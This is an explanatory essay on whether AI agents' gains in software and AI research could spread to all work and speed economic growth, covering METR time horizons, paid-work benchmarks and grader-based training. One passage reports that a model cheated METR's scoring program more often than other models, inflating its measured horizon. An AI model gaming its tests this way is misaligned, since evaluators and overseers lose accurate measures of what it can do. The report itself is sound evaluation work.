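# Whether AI progress could spread from AI research to all work, and what that would do to the economy and society

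## What is being claimed?

Most current artificial intelligence (AI) systems are built on language models, programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and use them to produce text, computer code or commands for other software. Early models only answered questions, but newer ones can also work as agents, which pursue a goal by trying something, looking at the result and trying again, sometimes for hours. Agents have improved fastest at software engineering, mathematics and AI research, where a computer can often check whether an answer is right. Some researchers and heads of AI companies expect this improvement to spread to nearly all work and raise economic growth above any rate a large country has sustained, while many economists expect far more ordinary effects.

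The two camps are hard to compare, partly because "AI will transform the economy" packs several claims into one. Laid out in order, they form a chain of four links:

1. AI agents get better at software and AI research.
2. The skill spreads to other work, including work whose results are slow or difficult to check.
3. Firms and governments put the agents to use.
4. Output grows much faster, and society changes with it.

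Each link can fail even if the earlier ones hold. The first is mostly documented already, but the pace could slow. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from February 2026, predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores) accounts for a sizeable share of what developers spend on computing power.

The second link is less certain. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that it may not have sped up on tasks without automatic checks. Models that score well can also fall short on real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for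 its employees, including the two models at the top of its general index of AI capability.

Suppose an agent could do all of a hospital's billing. The hospital would still have to buy it, connect it to the patient records and settle who answers for its mistakes, so the third link may not hold until years after the second does. The fourth can fail even if agents are widely adopted. If the work they take over accounts for a small part of all spending, or if production still has to wait for a building site or a clinical trial, output may keep growing at about its old rate.

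The whole chain is also less likely than any one of its links. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the last three links has an 80% chance of holding if the link before it holds. The chance that all three hold is then about 51%. But one link can make another more likely, since agents that are good at AI research might find ways to train the skills that agents still lack. There is some evidence of this kind of feedback. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a recent assessment of the AI company Anthropic that put its progress at roughly twice the earlier rate.

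Public argument often goes straight from evidence about the first link in the chain to a claim about the third. The usual starting point is a graph covering software tasks by METR, a non-profit research institute in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people who share the graph usually imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

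### The basic terms

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little or no human help. It consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, carries out its actions and returns the results to it. Companies sometimes use "agent" more loosely, for any chatbot that can search the web or fill in a form.

AI research, which much of the literature calls "AI R&D", is the work of designing, building, training and testing AI systems. It includes engineering, such as writing and debugging the code for an experiment, and deciding which experiments are worth running. Authors who report that AI already does AI research often mean the engineering. For example, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents did significant engineering work at AI companies, which is a weaker claim than saying that agents could run a research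 programme.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Other definitions require only that a system match an ordinary person across mental tasks, and others include physical work, which is much harder to achieve. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a system and disagree on whether it is AGI. All of these definitions describe what a system can do, so AGI belongs to the second link, and it could exist for some time before firms made much use of it.

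Transformative AI is AI that affects the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The definition doesn't depend on how the system works or how general it is, so a collection of narrow systems could qualify. Because it requires an actual effect, it excludes an AGI that nobody deployed. Some authors also use the agricultural revolution as a comparison. Others define transformative AI by a rate of economic growth, which is easier to forecast but leaves out political or military change that would not appear in economic output.

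Explosive growth means economic output growing about ten times faster than it does today. Authors usually put the threshold between 15% and 30% a year. Part of this range comes from the choice of starting point. Rich countries grow at roughly 2% a year and the world at roughly 3%, so ten times faster is 20% for rich countries and 30% for the world. In a 2021 report on AI and growth, the researcher Tom Davidson used 30% a year for world output. A forecaster who thinks explosive growth is unlikely at the 30% threshold may still give 15% a substantial chance.

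### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate (50% unless stated otherwise). Task length is the time a skilled human needs. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* because ordinary test scores are hard to interpret and models now reach the top of each new test so quickly. Using human time also puts very different tasks on a common scale (*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, 2025).

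In the first of the method's three steps, METR collects tasks and finds out how long they take people. The original set had 170 tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. One task of about an hour was to write a program that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples. An eight-hour task was to speed up a share-trading simulator thirtyfold. Professionals with about five years' experience on average made more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, an average that limits the effect of one very slow person. For 21 tasks, METR had no timed attempts and used researchers' estimates.

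Agents then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each in the original study, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. In the last step METR fits a curve for each agent, with success falling as tasks get longer:

P(success) = s(b × log2(h/t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's time horizon, b is the slope, and s is the logistic function, s(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When a task is as long as the horizon, the logarithm of h/t is 0 and the chance of success is s(0), or one half, so h is the 50% horizon. Each doubling of the task's length lowers the log-odds of success by b, where the log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the same curve as log-odds = α − β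 log2(t). Their β is b, and the horizon is 2^(α/β), the value of t at which the log-odds are zero.

If b = 0.6, the agent succeeds on about 65% of tasks half as long as its 50% horizon, 35% of tasks twice as long and 23% of tasks four times as long. The 80% horizon is the t at which s(0.6 × log2(h/t)) = 0.8. The log-odds of 0.8 are ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or 1.386, so log2(h/t) = 1.386/0.6 = 2.31 and h/t = 2^2.31, or about 5. The 80% horizon is therefore about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

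This is close to what METR has usually found. Kwa and colleagues reported 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) noted that METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 5.5. But the slope differs between models. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives METR's figures for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as about 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 2.75, which implies a slope of about 0.95.

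Higher standards of reliability shorten the horizon much more. With b = 0.6, the 99% horizon would be about 1/200 of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would reach 99% only on tasks of about eight minutes or less. Nobody has checked that the curve holds at 99%. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, and very short ones. Still, the calculation matters for the third link, since few firms would hand over a job that goes wrong half the time unless a person or a program can catch the failures cheaply.

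METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the institute keeps its measurements, addresses most of the common misreadings of the horizon. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent runs; agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The parts of a task also have to be connected, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

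The human testers in METR's comparison were also newcomers, who had the skills but did not know the project, like a freelancer on the first day. When Kwa and colleagues used real repairs to METR's own code as tasks, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the agents' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. An agent with an eight-hour horizon is therefore some way from doing what an experienced employee does in a day.

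METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI can automate all jobs, because METR's tasks are cleaner than most paid work and come mainly from a few technical fields. Horizons vary widely between fields, and models still do worse than people on METR's newer tests of judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from company data that horizons on real research work inside OpenAI and Google are dozens of times shorter than METR-based estimates.

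### The trend in software

Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizon of each leading model against its release date. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, released in 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Over that period the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The paper first appeared in March 2025, and the seven-month figure is now out of date, though people still quote it.

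In January 2026 METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, at 196 days. It was much shorter over recent periods, at 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, but part of that drop came from the change in tasks, since the old set gave 165 and 109 days for the same periods. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest, so the evidence was weakest for the longest tasks, the range the newest models have reached.

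By the spring, the tasks in the set were too easy to measure the models reliably. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It has since built harder tasks. Using these, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on work with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows about tenfold each year, compared with a little over threefold if it doubles every seven months.

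*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) notes that most human times in the new set are estimates, so the 27 hours could be well off. The doubling time looks more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the human times behind METR's graph in several ways and found that the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%, though the horizons themselves changed a good deal.

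Forecasters have had trouble keeping up, or at least have felt that way. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. By March she was calling her January forecasts for software much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The November figure of 27 hours, on a different set of tasks, was close to her original guess.

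People often extend the trend to a task that would take a person a full working year, about 2,000 hours. That is about 74 times as long as 27 hours, or about 6.2 doublings. The trend would reach a work-year in about 22 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months, or about 43 months if each takes seven. Counted from November 2026, the dates are September 2028 and the middle of 2030.

This is arithmetic, not a forecast, because it assumes a fixed doubling time and extends far beyond the longest tasks on which people have been timed. If today's true horizon were half as long, 13.5 hours, the date would be one doubling later, or 3.6 months at the recent pace. Requiring 80% reliability adds 2.3 doublings when b = 0.6, which moves the date from 22 months away to about 31. Measuring the work-year at an experienced insider's speed adds 8 to 15 months, since contractors take 5 to 18 times as long as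 maintainers. The choice between the recent pace and the older one changes the date more than any one of these corrections, though several together could change it as much. With either pace, the result covers only well-specified software tasks and is not evidence about the second link.

### The arithmetic of growth

Output, the value of everything an economy produces in a year, doubles far more slowly than the time horizon. The claims about the fourth link concern how much that could change. If output grows at a steady yearly rate g, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

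| Growth per year | Years to double | Output after 10 years (today = 1) | Output after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 3% | 23 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 15% | 5 | 4.0 | 33 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 14 | 706 |

At 2% growth a year, output doubles about every 35 years. At 15% it doubles about every five years, and at 30% about every 2.6 years. The two thresholds for explosive growth, 15% and 30%, are far apart. After 25 years, an economy growing at 30% would be more than twenty times as large as one that started at the same size and grew at 15%.

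Many estimates of AI's effect fall near the second row. Adding a percentage point to 2% annual growth would be a large effect for a single technology and would cut the doubling time from 35 years to 23, but it would not come near explosive growth. Economists also distinguish a lasting rise in the growth rate from a one-off gain in the level of output. If AI made an economy 10% more productive over ten years and then added nothing further, growth would run at about 3% for the decade and then return to 2%. The economy would stay 10% richer than it would otherwise have been, but it would again need 35 years to double.

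## Do the gains appear outside software?

METR's graph covers software tasks, so it can't show whether agents are improving as fast at other work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, was the first systematic attempt to find out. It used nine existing benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) and almost no new experiments. METR chose benchmarks where it could estimate how long the tasks take people and where many leading models already had public scores.

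Most of those scores were a single percentage for a whole benchmark, but the original method needs a result for every task. METR therefore assumed that the slope b was 0.6, the average on its own software tasks, and found the horizon at which the formula would give the published score. On an imaginary benchmark with three tasks that take people 5, 20 and 80 minutes, an agent that scores 50% would have a horizon of 20 minutes, and one that scores 90% would have a horizon of 6.4 hours, nearly five times the length of the longest task. High scores can therefore give horizons longer than any task in the benchmark, and METR warned that many of its figures were extrapolations of this kind. When METR compared the two methods on its own software tasks, the new estimate was always within a factor of two of the original result and usually within 25%.

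The best models of early 2025 had similar time horizons on science questions, mathematics problems and coding, at roughly 50 to 200 minutes, and these horizons doubled every two to six months. METR's software tasks were in the middle of the range, with a horizon of about 100 minutes and a doubling time of about four months.

Agents were far worse at using a computer the way an office worker does, by clicking and typing in ordinary programs and websites. Their horizons on these tasks were about two minutes, 40 to 100 times shorter than in software, but doubled about as fast. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, or about two years at four months each. Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain some of the gap, since OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, traced 75% of failures to them. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. Over five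 years, that rate multiplies a horizon by 8, while doubling every four months multiplies it by about 33,000.

METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, but it had looked at a narrow range of work. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that the nine benchmarks mostly leave out. Benchmark tasks also take few resources to run and score, which makes them easy to train on, and people may tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon. Some of METR's figures for how long tasks take people were rough. For one mathematics contest, it estimated how long a strong student should spend on each question. It also had too few domains with short horizons to tell whether those domains would catch up or stagnate.

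These figures describe models from early 2025. If the horizon for computer use had kept doubling every four months, it would have reached about an hour by November 2026, but this is an extrapolation. By 2025, the measure had begun to fail on science questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science problems, the best models did almost as well on questions that take people a long time as on quick ones, so their horizon couldn't be estimated reliably.

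### When longer does not mean harder

A time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. The slope b measures the strength of this link. METR excluded a benchmark if most models had a slope below 0.25 on it, which means doubling a task's length raised the odds of failure by less than about 28%.

The length of a video had little effect on how well models answered questions about it. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about clips shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Taken literally, those scores give the model a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, but they don't suggest that it could do a 16-hour job. One possible reason was that long videos contain a lot of irrelevant footage, so METR ran a small OpenAI model on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that records how much of each video a viewer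 needs. Length still made almost no difference. METR's explanation is that a longer video doesn't add steps to the question. A long programming task is hard because many steps have to go right in sequence, whereas a question about a film may depend on the same two or three moments whether the film lasts a minute or an hour.

Price predicted success no better than video length did. SWE-Lancer is a set of real freelance programming jobs, each with the fee the client paid. OpenAI's o1 model was about as likely to complete an expensive job as a cheap one. This surprised METR because the work looks so similar to tasks on which the time a person takes does predict success.

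Even in software, the link between task length and difficulty is uneven. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They dropped the formula's assumption that each doubling of length adds the same difficulty. Instead, they estimated each task's difficulty largely from which models had solved it, and fitted a curve for how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty rose fairly steadily up to about two minutes, hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes, and steadily again after that. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold jumps on the graph. The new curve predicted results not used to fit it better than a straight line did on all 12 of the scores they calculated, though for the strongest models the two nearly coincide.

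This is a bigger problem for the units on the graph than for the trend. Nguyen and Fithian also scored each model's ability in abstract units instead of minutes. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. So the graph seems to track software ability well, even if an extra hour doesn't mean the same thing everywhere on it. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential, but they see no reason why difficulty should keep rising at the same rate beyond about 30 hours, where the supply of tasks runs out.

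Like GPT-5, other models often pass a given task every time or fail it every time. If an agent's chance of success depended only on how long a task takes humans, as the standard formula assumes, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts in METR's data would be all successes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were. The time a task takes humans is therefore only a rough guide to whether an agent can do it.

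Cheating also makes horizons harder to measure, because an agent that fools the scoring program gets a longer horizon without doing the work. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat. The model cheated at a higher rate than any other public model METR had run with the same scaffold.

Outside software, the time a task takes a human may be even more weakly linked to its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite an April 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues in which human time poorly predicted AI success across a broad range of paid tasks. For much of the economy, AI's success rate on realistic work is probably more informative than a time horizon.

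### Tests that use paid work

Several groups have built tests of this kind, with very different results. In September 2025 OpenAI released GDPval, which covers 44 occupations, including nursing and law. Each task is to produce a finished piece of work, such as a care plan or a legal brief, and professionals compare the model's version with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The best model at the time matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons. A month later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to a standard a client would accept.

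Both scores are more than a year old and belong to models that developers have since replaced, but the contrast is still useful. Each GDPval task comes with the files and a precise brief, and requires one document. A freelance project has many parts, and one broken file can make the whole delivery worthless, so an agent can do well on most of the parts and still fail the project.

Companies still quote GDPval when they release a new model, but Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue in *GDPx* that it is inadequate for current models because OpenAI designed it when agents barely existed. They worked with 14 specialist data suppliers to build a harder benchmark covering 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance, law and software engineering. In November 2026 the best model scored 12%, and almost every model scored zero in finance and law.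 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best in chip design and quantitative trading, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in materials science and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in biology.

Kan and colleagues wanted a benchmark that the best models would mostly fail, so the 12% doesn't measure how much of the work in these fields AI can do. They describe how much expertise it takes to write a finance task that those models solve less than 20% of the time. Safety filters also lowered some models' scores in biology, cybersecurity and AI alignment. Kan and colleagues deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few other sectors. These choices are reasonable for comparing leading models, but they make the benchmark a poor sample of the economy.

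The legal scores depend heavily on which tasks are tested. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, has its own benchmark of realistic legal work. Todd (2026) reports in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* that GPT-5.4 could not complete any of the benchmark's tasks in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. So in November, the best models scored about zero on one legal test and about 16% on another. The rise from zero to 16% in eight months is more informative than either score, because the test stayed the same while the models changed.

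Finance has a similar puzzle. Ken Griffin, who runs one of the world's largest hedge funds, called AI's output mostly "garbage" in January 2026. Todd quotes him four months later describing agents that did in hours or days work that had taken people with master's degrees and doctorates weeks or months. This is one executive's account, but it is compatible with the near-zero finance scores on GDPx, because a benchmark made of tasks that agents mostly fail doesn't measure the routine analysis they have already taken over.

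### Work that needs judgement

Most professional benchmarks still have some agreed way to mark an answer. In their November 2026 report, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks where success is largely a matter of judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability. METR's researchers scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

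The designs are getting better, though. A year earlier METR rated models "clearly below the bar" on this task, and it now rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". This seems to conflict a little with the finding that no design was useful. Perhaps a design can be competent enough to pass and still not be worth a researcher's time. Faisal notes that the report has only a few judgement tasks, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

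An earlier METR evaluation shows more clearly what poor judgement looks like in an agent. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a more open-ended research task, the same model chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading-edge research projects that last several weeks. The model was weak at deciding what was worth doing, and an agent doesn't have to decide that when a task comes with an automatic check.

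Todd accepts that models are worse at such work but argues that they are only a couple of years behind and improving quickly. The main example is LMCA, a collection of more than a thousand arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI safety from the non-profit Redwood Research. Experts and a model each score the arguments, and researchers compare the scores. Models have improved steadily for three years, and if the trend continues they will match the experts in the first half of 2028. LMCA is now in regular use as a test. METR (2026), for example, included it in its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1.

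This is good evidence that one kind of judgement is improving. But rating an argument is easier to test than producing a good one, because the ratings can be compared with experts' scores. METR's design task has no such scores to compare against, and the model has to come up with the idea itself. Todd also acknowledges that conceptual reasoning, creative writing and research taste (the ability to choose promising problems and experiments) may be improving more slowly than other skills.

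### Real work inside the AI companies

Agents can be tested more directly on the tasks that people actually give them, and AI companies have begun to publish results on such tasks from their own staff. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI followed it in November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The result that drew most attention, reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), was that agents finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours.

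The two statements are compatible, because the September statement gives no success rate. With a slope of 0.6, a 46% success rate at two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. That is about a tenth of the 27 hours that METR found for the best public models on checkable tasks. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI acknowledged that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones.

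Naam makes the comparison at 80% success, where the gap is much larger. In the company data, the 80% horizon is about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Google's figures come from the model card (a technical summary) for Gemini 4 Argon. Faisal gives 16 minutes for OpenAI after an adjustment. For the benchmark figures, Naam converted scores on Epoch AI's general capability index into METR-style horizons. The table also includes *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 that described very fast progress.

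| Benchmark or forecast horizon at 80% success | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, converted from its index score | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Leading model on 1 September 2026, converted from its index score (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

The same-model comparison is the fairest test of the benchmarks, because the leading model's much larger multiples partly reflect differences between models, not between benchmarks and real work.

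Naam responds to three objections. One is that the index may be the wrong starting point, because the benchmark horizons are conversions rather than METR measurements. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

The remaining objection is that some of the delegated tasks may be impossible, which could considerably lower the measured 80% horizon. Suppose nobody could complete 15% of the tasks, because data are missing or the idea behind the task is wrong. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones. With a slope of 0.6, that cuts the measured 80% horizon to a fifth of what it would otherwise be. If 20% were impossible, no agent could reliably reach 80% at any task length. The effect on a 50% horizon is far smaller, which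 may partly explain why the gap looks closer to tenfold at 50%.

The gap may also depend on whose time is measured. If OpenAI's times are those of its own researchers, and newcomers are again 5 to 18 times slower than insiders, a task that takes an insider 12 minutes might take one of METR's testers between one and four hours. This alone would shrink the gap from 33 times to between 2 and 7 times. That would support the benchmarks as measurements, but the agents would be no more useful to OpenAI, which has to compare them with the researchers it already employs.

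Whether the gap is growing matters more than its size. If it stayed at a factor of 33, which is about five doublings at 3.6 months each, real work would follow the same path as the benchmarks about a year and a half later. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. Faisal estimates that the gap has roughly tripled since June. If it kept widening, real research work would follow a slower trend, and dates based on the software trend would be far too early.

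Four months of data from one company isn't enough to settle this, partly because the tasks were probably changing. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work. If a two-hour task in October was messier than a two-hour task in June, success rates could stall even while the agents improved. To separate changes in the agents from changes in the tasks, a company would have to test each new model on the same set of old tasks.

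## How could skill spread to work that is hard to check?

When agents lag behind in a field compared with software, the gap can stay the same, grow or shrink, depending on how fast the horizon doubles in each. If the software horizon doubles every d₁ months and the lagging one every d₂ months, the ratio of the first to the second after t months is today's ratio multiplied by 2^(t/d₁ − t/d₂).

The table assumes that software doubles every four months and that the other field starts 50-fold behind, about as far behind as METR found computer use to be. The 20-month rate is METR's figure for Tesla's self-driving software, and the three-month rate is invented.

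| Pattern | Doubling time of the lagging field | Gap after 2 years | Gap after 5 years | Time to reach software's present level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant lag | 4 months | 50-fold | 50-fold | 23 months |
| Widening gap | 20 months | 1,400-fold | 205,000-fold | 9.4 years |
| Catch-up | 3 months | 12.5-fold | 1.6-fold | 17 months |

The last column matters most to an employer, who wants to know when an agent can do the job, not how far ahead software is by then. That date comes only six months later if the lag behind software stays constant than if other work catches up, but most of a decade later if the gap widens.

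### Why checkable tasks improved first

Developers first train a model to predict text, which is called pretraining. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and training makes whatever the model did in the successful attempts more likely. The cycle then repeats with new problems.

Training AI by trial and error requires a large supply of problems, a setting where failure does no harm, and a grader that is almost always right. Software and mathematics have all three. According to the online explainer *Why AI runs away in verifiable domains*, developers can generate almost unlimited coding tasks from competition problems, variations on them, and real bug reports.

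Automatic marking is also cheap. At one cent each, a million attempts cost $10,000 to mark. If an expert paid $100 an hour spent half an hour on each, marking them would cost $50 million. Some work can't be attempted and marked a million times at any price. A company's strategy may take five years to succeed or fail, and nobody can rerun those years with a different strategy. A patient may recover despite poor care, and no hospital would let an agent fail on a thousand patients to learn.

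Another disadvantage of long tasks is that a pass or fail mark carries at most one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question, whether the attempt lasted a minute or a day. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, each mark carries about 0.08 bits on average.

Jason Wei, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a "verifier's law", a rule of thumb that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it (summarised in Wing's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*). But tasks can be hard to verify for different reasons, as *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out. A long contract is expensive to check, but a team of lawyers can do it. A drug trial gives a clear answer, but only after years. Experts may not agree on what makes a good funeral speech. More money helps only with the contract, which fits a commenter's prediction under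 the post that AI will automate expensive-to-check tasks much sooner than other hard-to-verify tasks.

### Transfer and pretraining

The easiest route for developers would be transfer, in which training on code and proofs also improves other work. A model that learns to test its own program and drop an approach that isn't working might do the same when preparing a budget. Chess is a discouraging precedent, because the programs that played it well could do nothing else. Epoch AI cites a rough calculation by Tamay Besiroglu in which a time horizon based on chess would have been hours or days for the AI systems of the early 1990s. Language models have a better chance of transfer because the same model writes both the code and the budget.

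The Epoch AI study that found progress had sped up is the closest thing to a test of transfer. The change seems to have come with reasoning models, which appeared in 2024. Developers train these models, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem before answering. If this training improved models at every kind of task, progress should have sped up on all of them.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three measures, the best description was separate trends for reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. The fourth, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It is also a coding test, but models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.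 The unfamiliar set-up alone may therefore have prevented the speed-up, even within programming. The evidence is weak because Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work are also evidence against easy transfer. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that six models had tried 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and could not yet automate the organisation's work. Hong tested newer models and got the same result.

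Pretraining is a slower but broader route. Its text includes contracts, care plans and novels. To predict the next word of a legal brief, a model has to learn something about how lawyers argue, and it can do so without anyone grading the brief. In Epoch AI's study, older, non-reasoning models improved at a third to a half of the rate of reasoning models, which gives a rough idea of the pace without heavy reinforcement learning. If AI's skill at software doubled every four months, its skill at hard-to-check work would double every 8 to 12 months at that slower rate. A field 50-fold behind would then need about four to six years to reach software's present level.

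Text also records finished work better than the failed attempts behind it. *EdgeBench*, a benchmark paper from Seed, a research group at the Chinese company ByteDance, argues that training text lacks much of the knowledge needed for practical tasks and that real work depends on repeated trial and error.

### Graders and practice environments

When no program can mark the answer, developers can use a rubric, a checklist that experts write for each task. A rubric for a care plan might include points for listing the patient's allergies and setting a date for review. A second model grades the answer against the rubric, and developers use the score in reinforcement learning as they would use a program's mark.

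Graders make mistakes, and these matter more when good answers are rare. Suppose a grader passes 95% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. If half of a model's answers are good, about 90% of those that pass are good. If a tenth are good, this falls to 51%, and if one in a hundred is good, it falls to 9%, so training would mostly reinforce bad work. To get back to about 90% in that last case, the grader would have to pass only one bad answer in a thousand. Graders are therefore most useful for improving work that a model already does fairly well and least useful for teaching it something new. The calculation also overstates how well graders work, because training pushes the model towards whichever bad answers pass.

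Better judges would ease the problem, and models are improving at judging. LMCA, the test in which models score philosophical arguments, measures this skill directly. Todd reports similar progress on another Redwood Research test, in which models comment on research notes about AI alignment and people grade the comments. If the LMCA trend holds until 2028, an AI could replace an expert in grading at least this kind of work.

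Developers can sometimes do without a grader by measuring a consequence of good judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026) did this for research taste in "TasteVal". Models designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the score depended on how much computing power the model needed to reach a given result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best of 24 experts on each task. This is strong evidence that a skill that looks like pure judgement can be trained. But the test only covers choices whose results appear within one project, and there is no similar score for choosing a field to work in for ten years.

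Practice environments extend the same idea to whole occupations. A developer could build a simulated accounting firm, with ledgers, emails and clients, and a program that compares the agent's accounts with the correct ones. Games show how fast performance can rise when there is a clear score. Mantell and Stewart report that the best models struggled at first with the strategy video game Slay the Spire, but within six months were winning more than nine runs in ten at its base difficulty. Some of that gain may come from general improvement in the models, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of practice.

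The harder problem is that nobody knows how to simulate some kinds of feedback. A simulated customer has only the tastes its designers gave it, so an agent that practises selling to it learns the designers' guesses about what customers want. Simulated practice may be good enough for bookkeeping, where the rules are written down, but it is much less useful for product design or investing, where the value comes from finding out what other people don't yet know.

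### Learning on the job

People learn most of these things by doing the work. Epoch AI's essay with the chess example uses email to show why this matters. A model can write a good email, but it lacks information such as what two colleagues agreed last week or whether its user wants the job on offer. An agent that learned such facts while working would need much less special training for each occupation.

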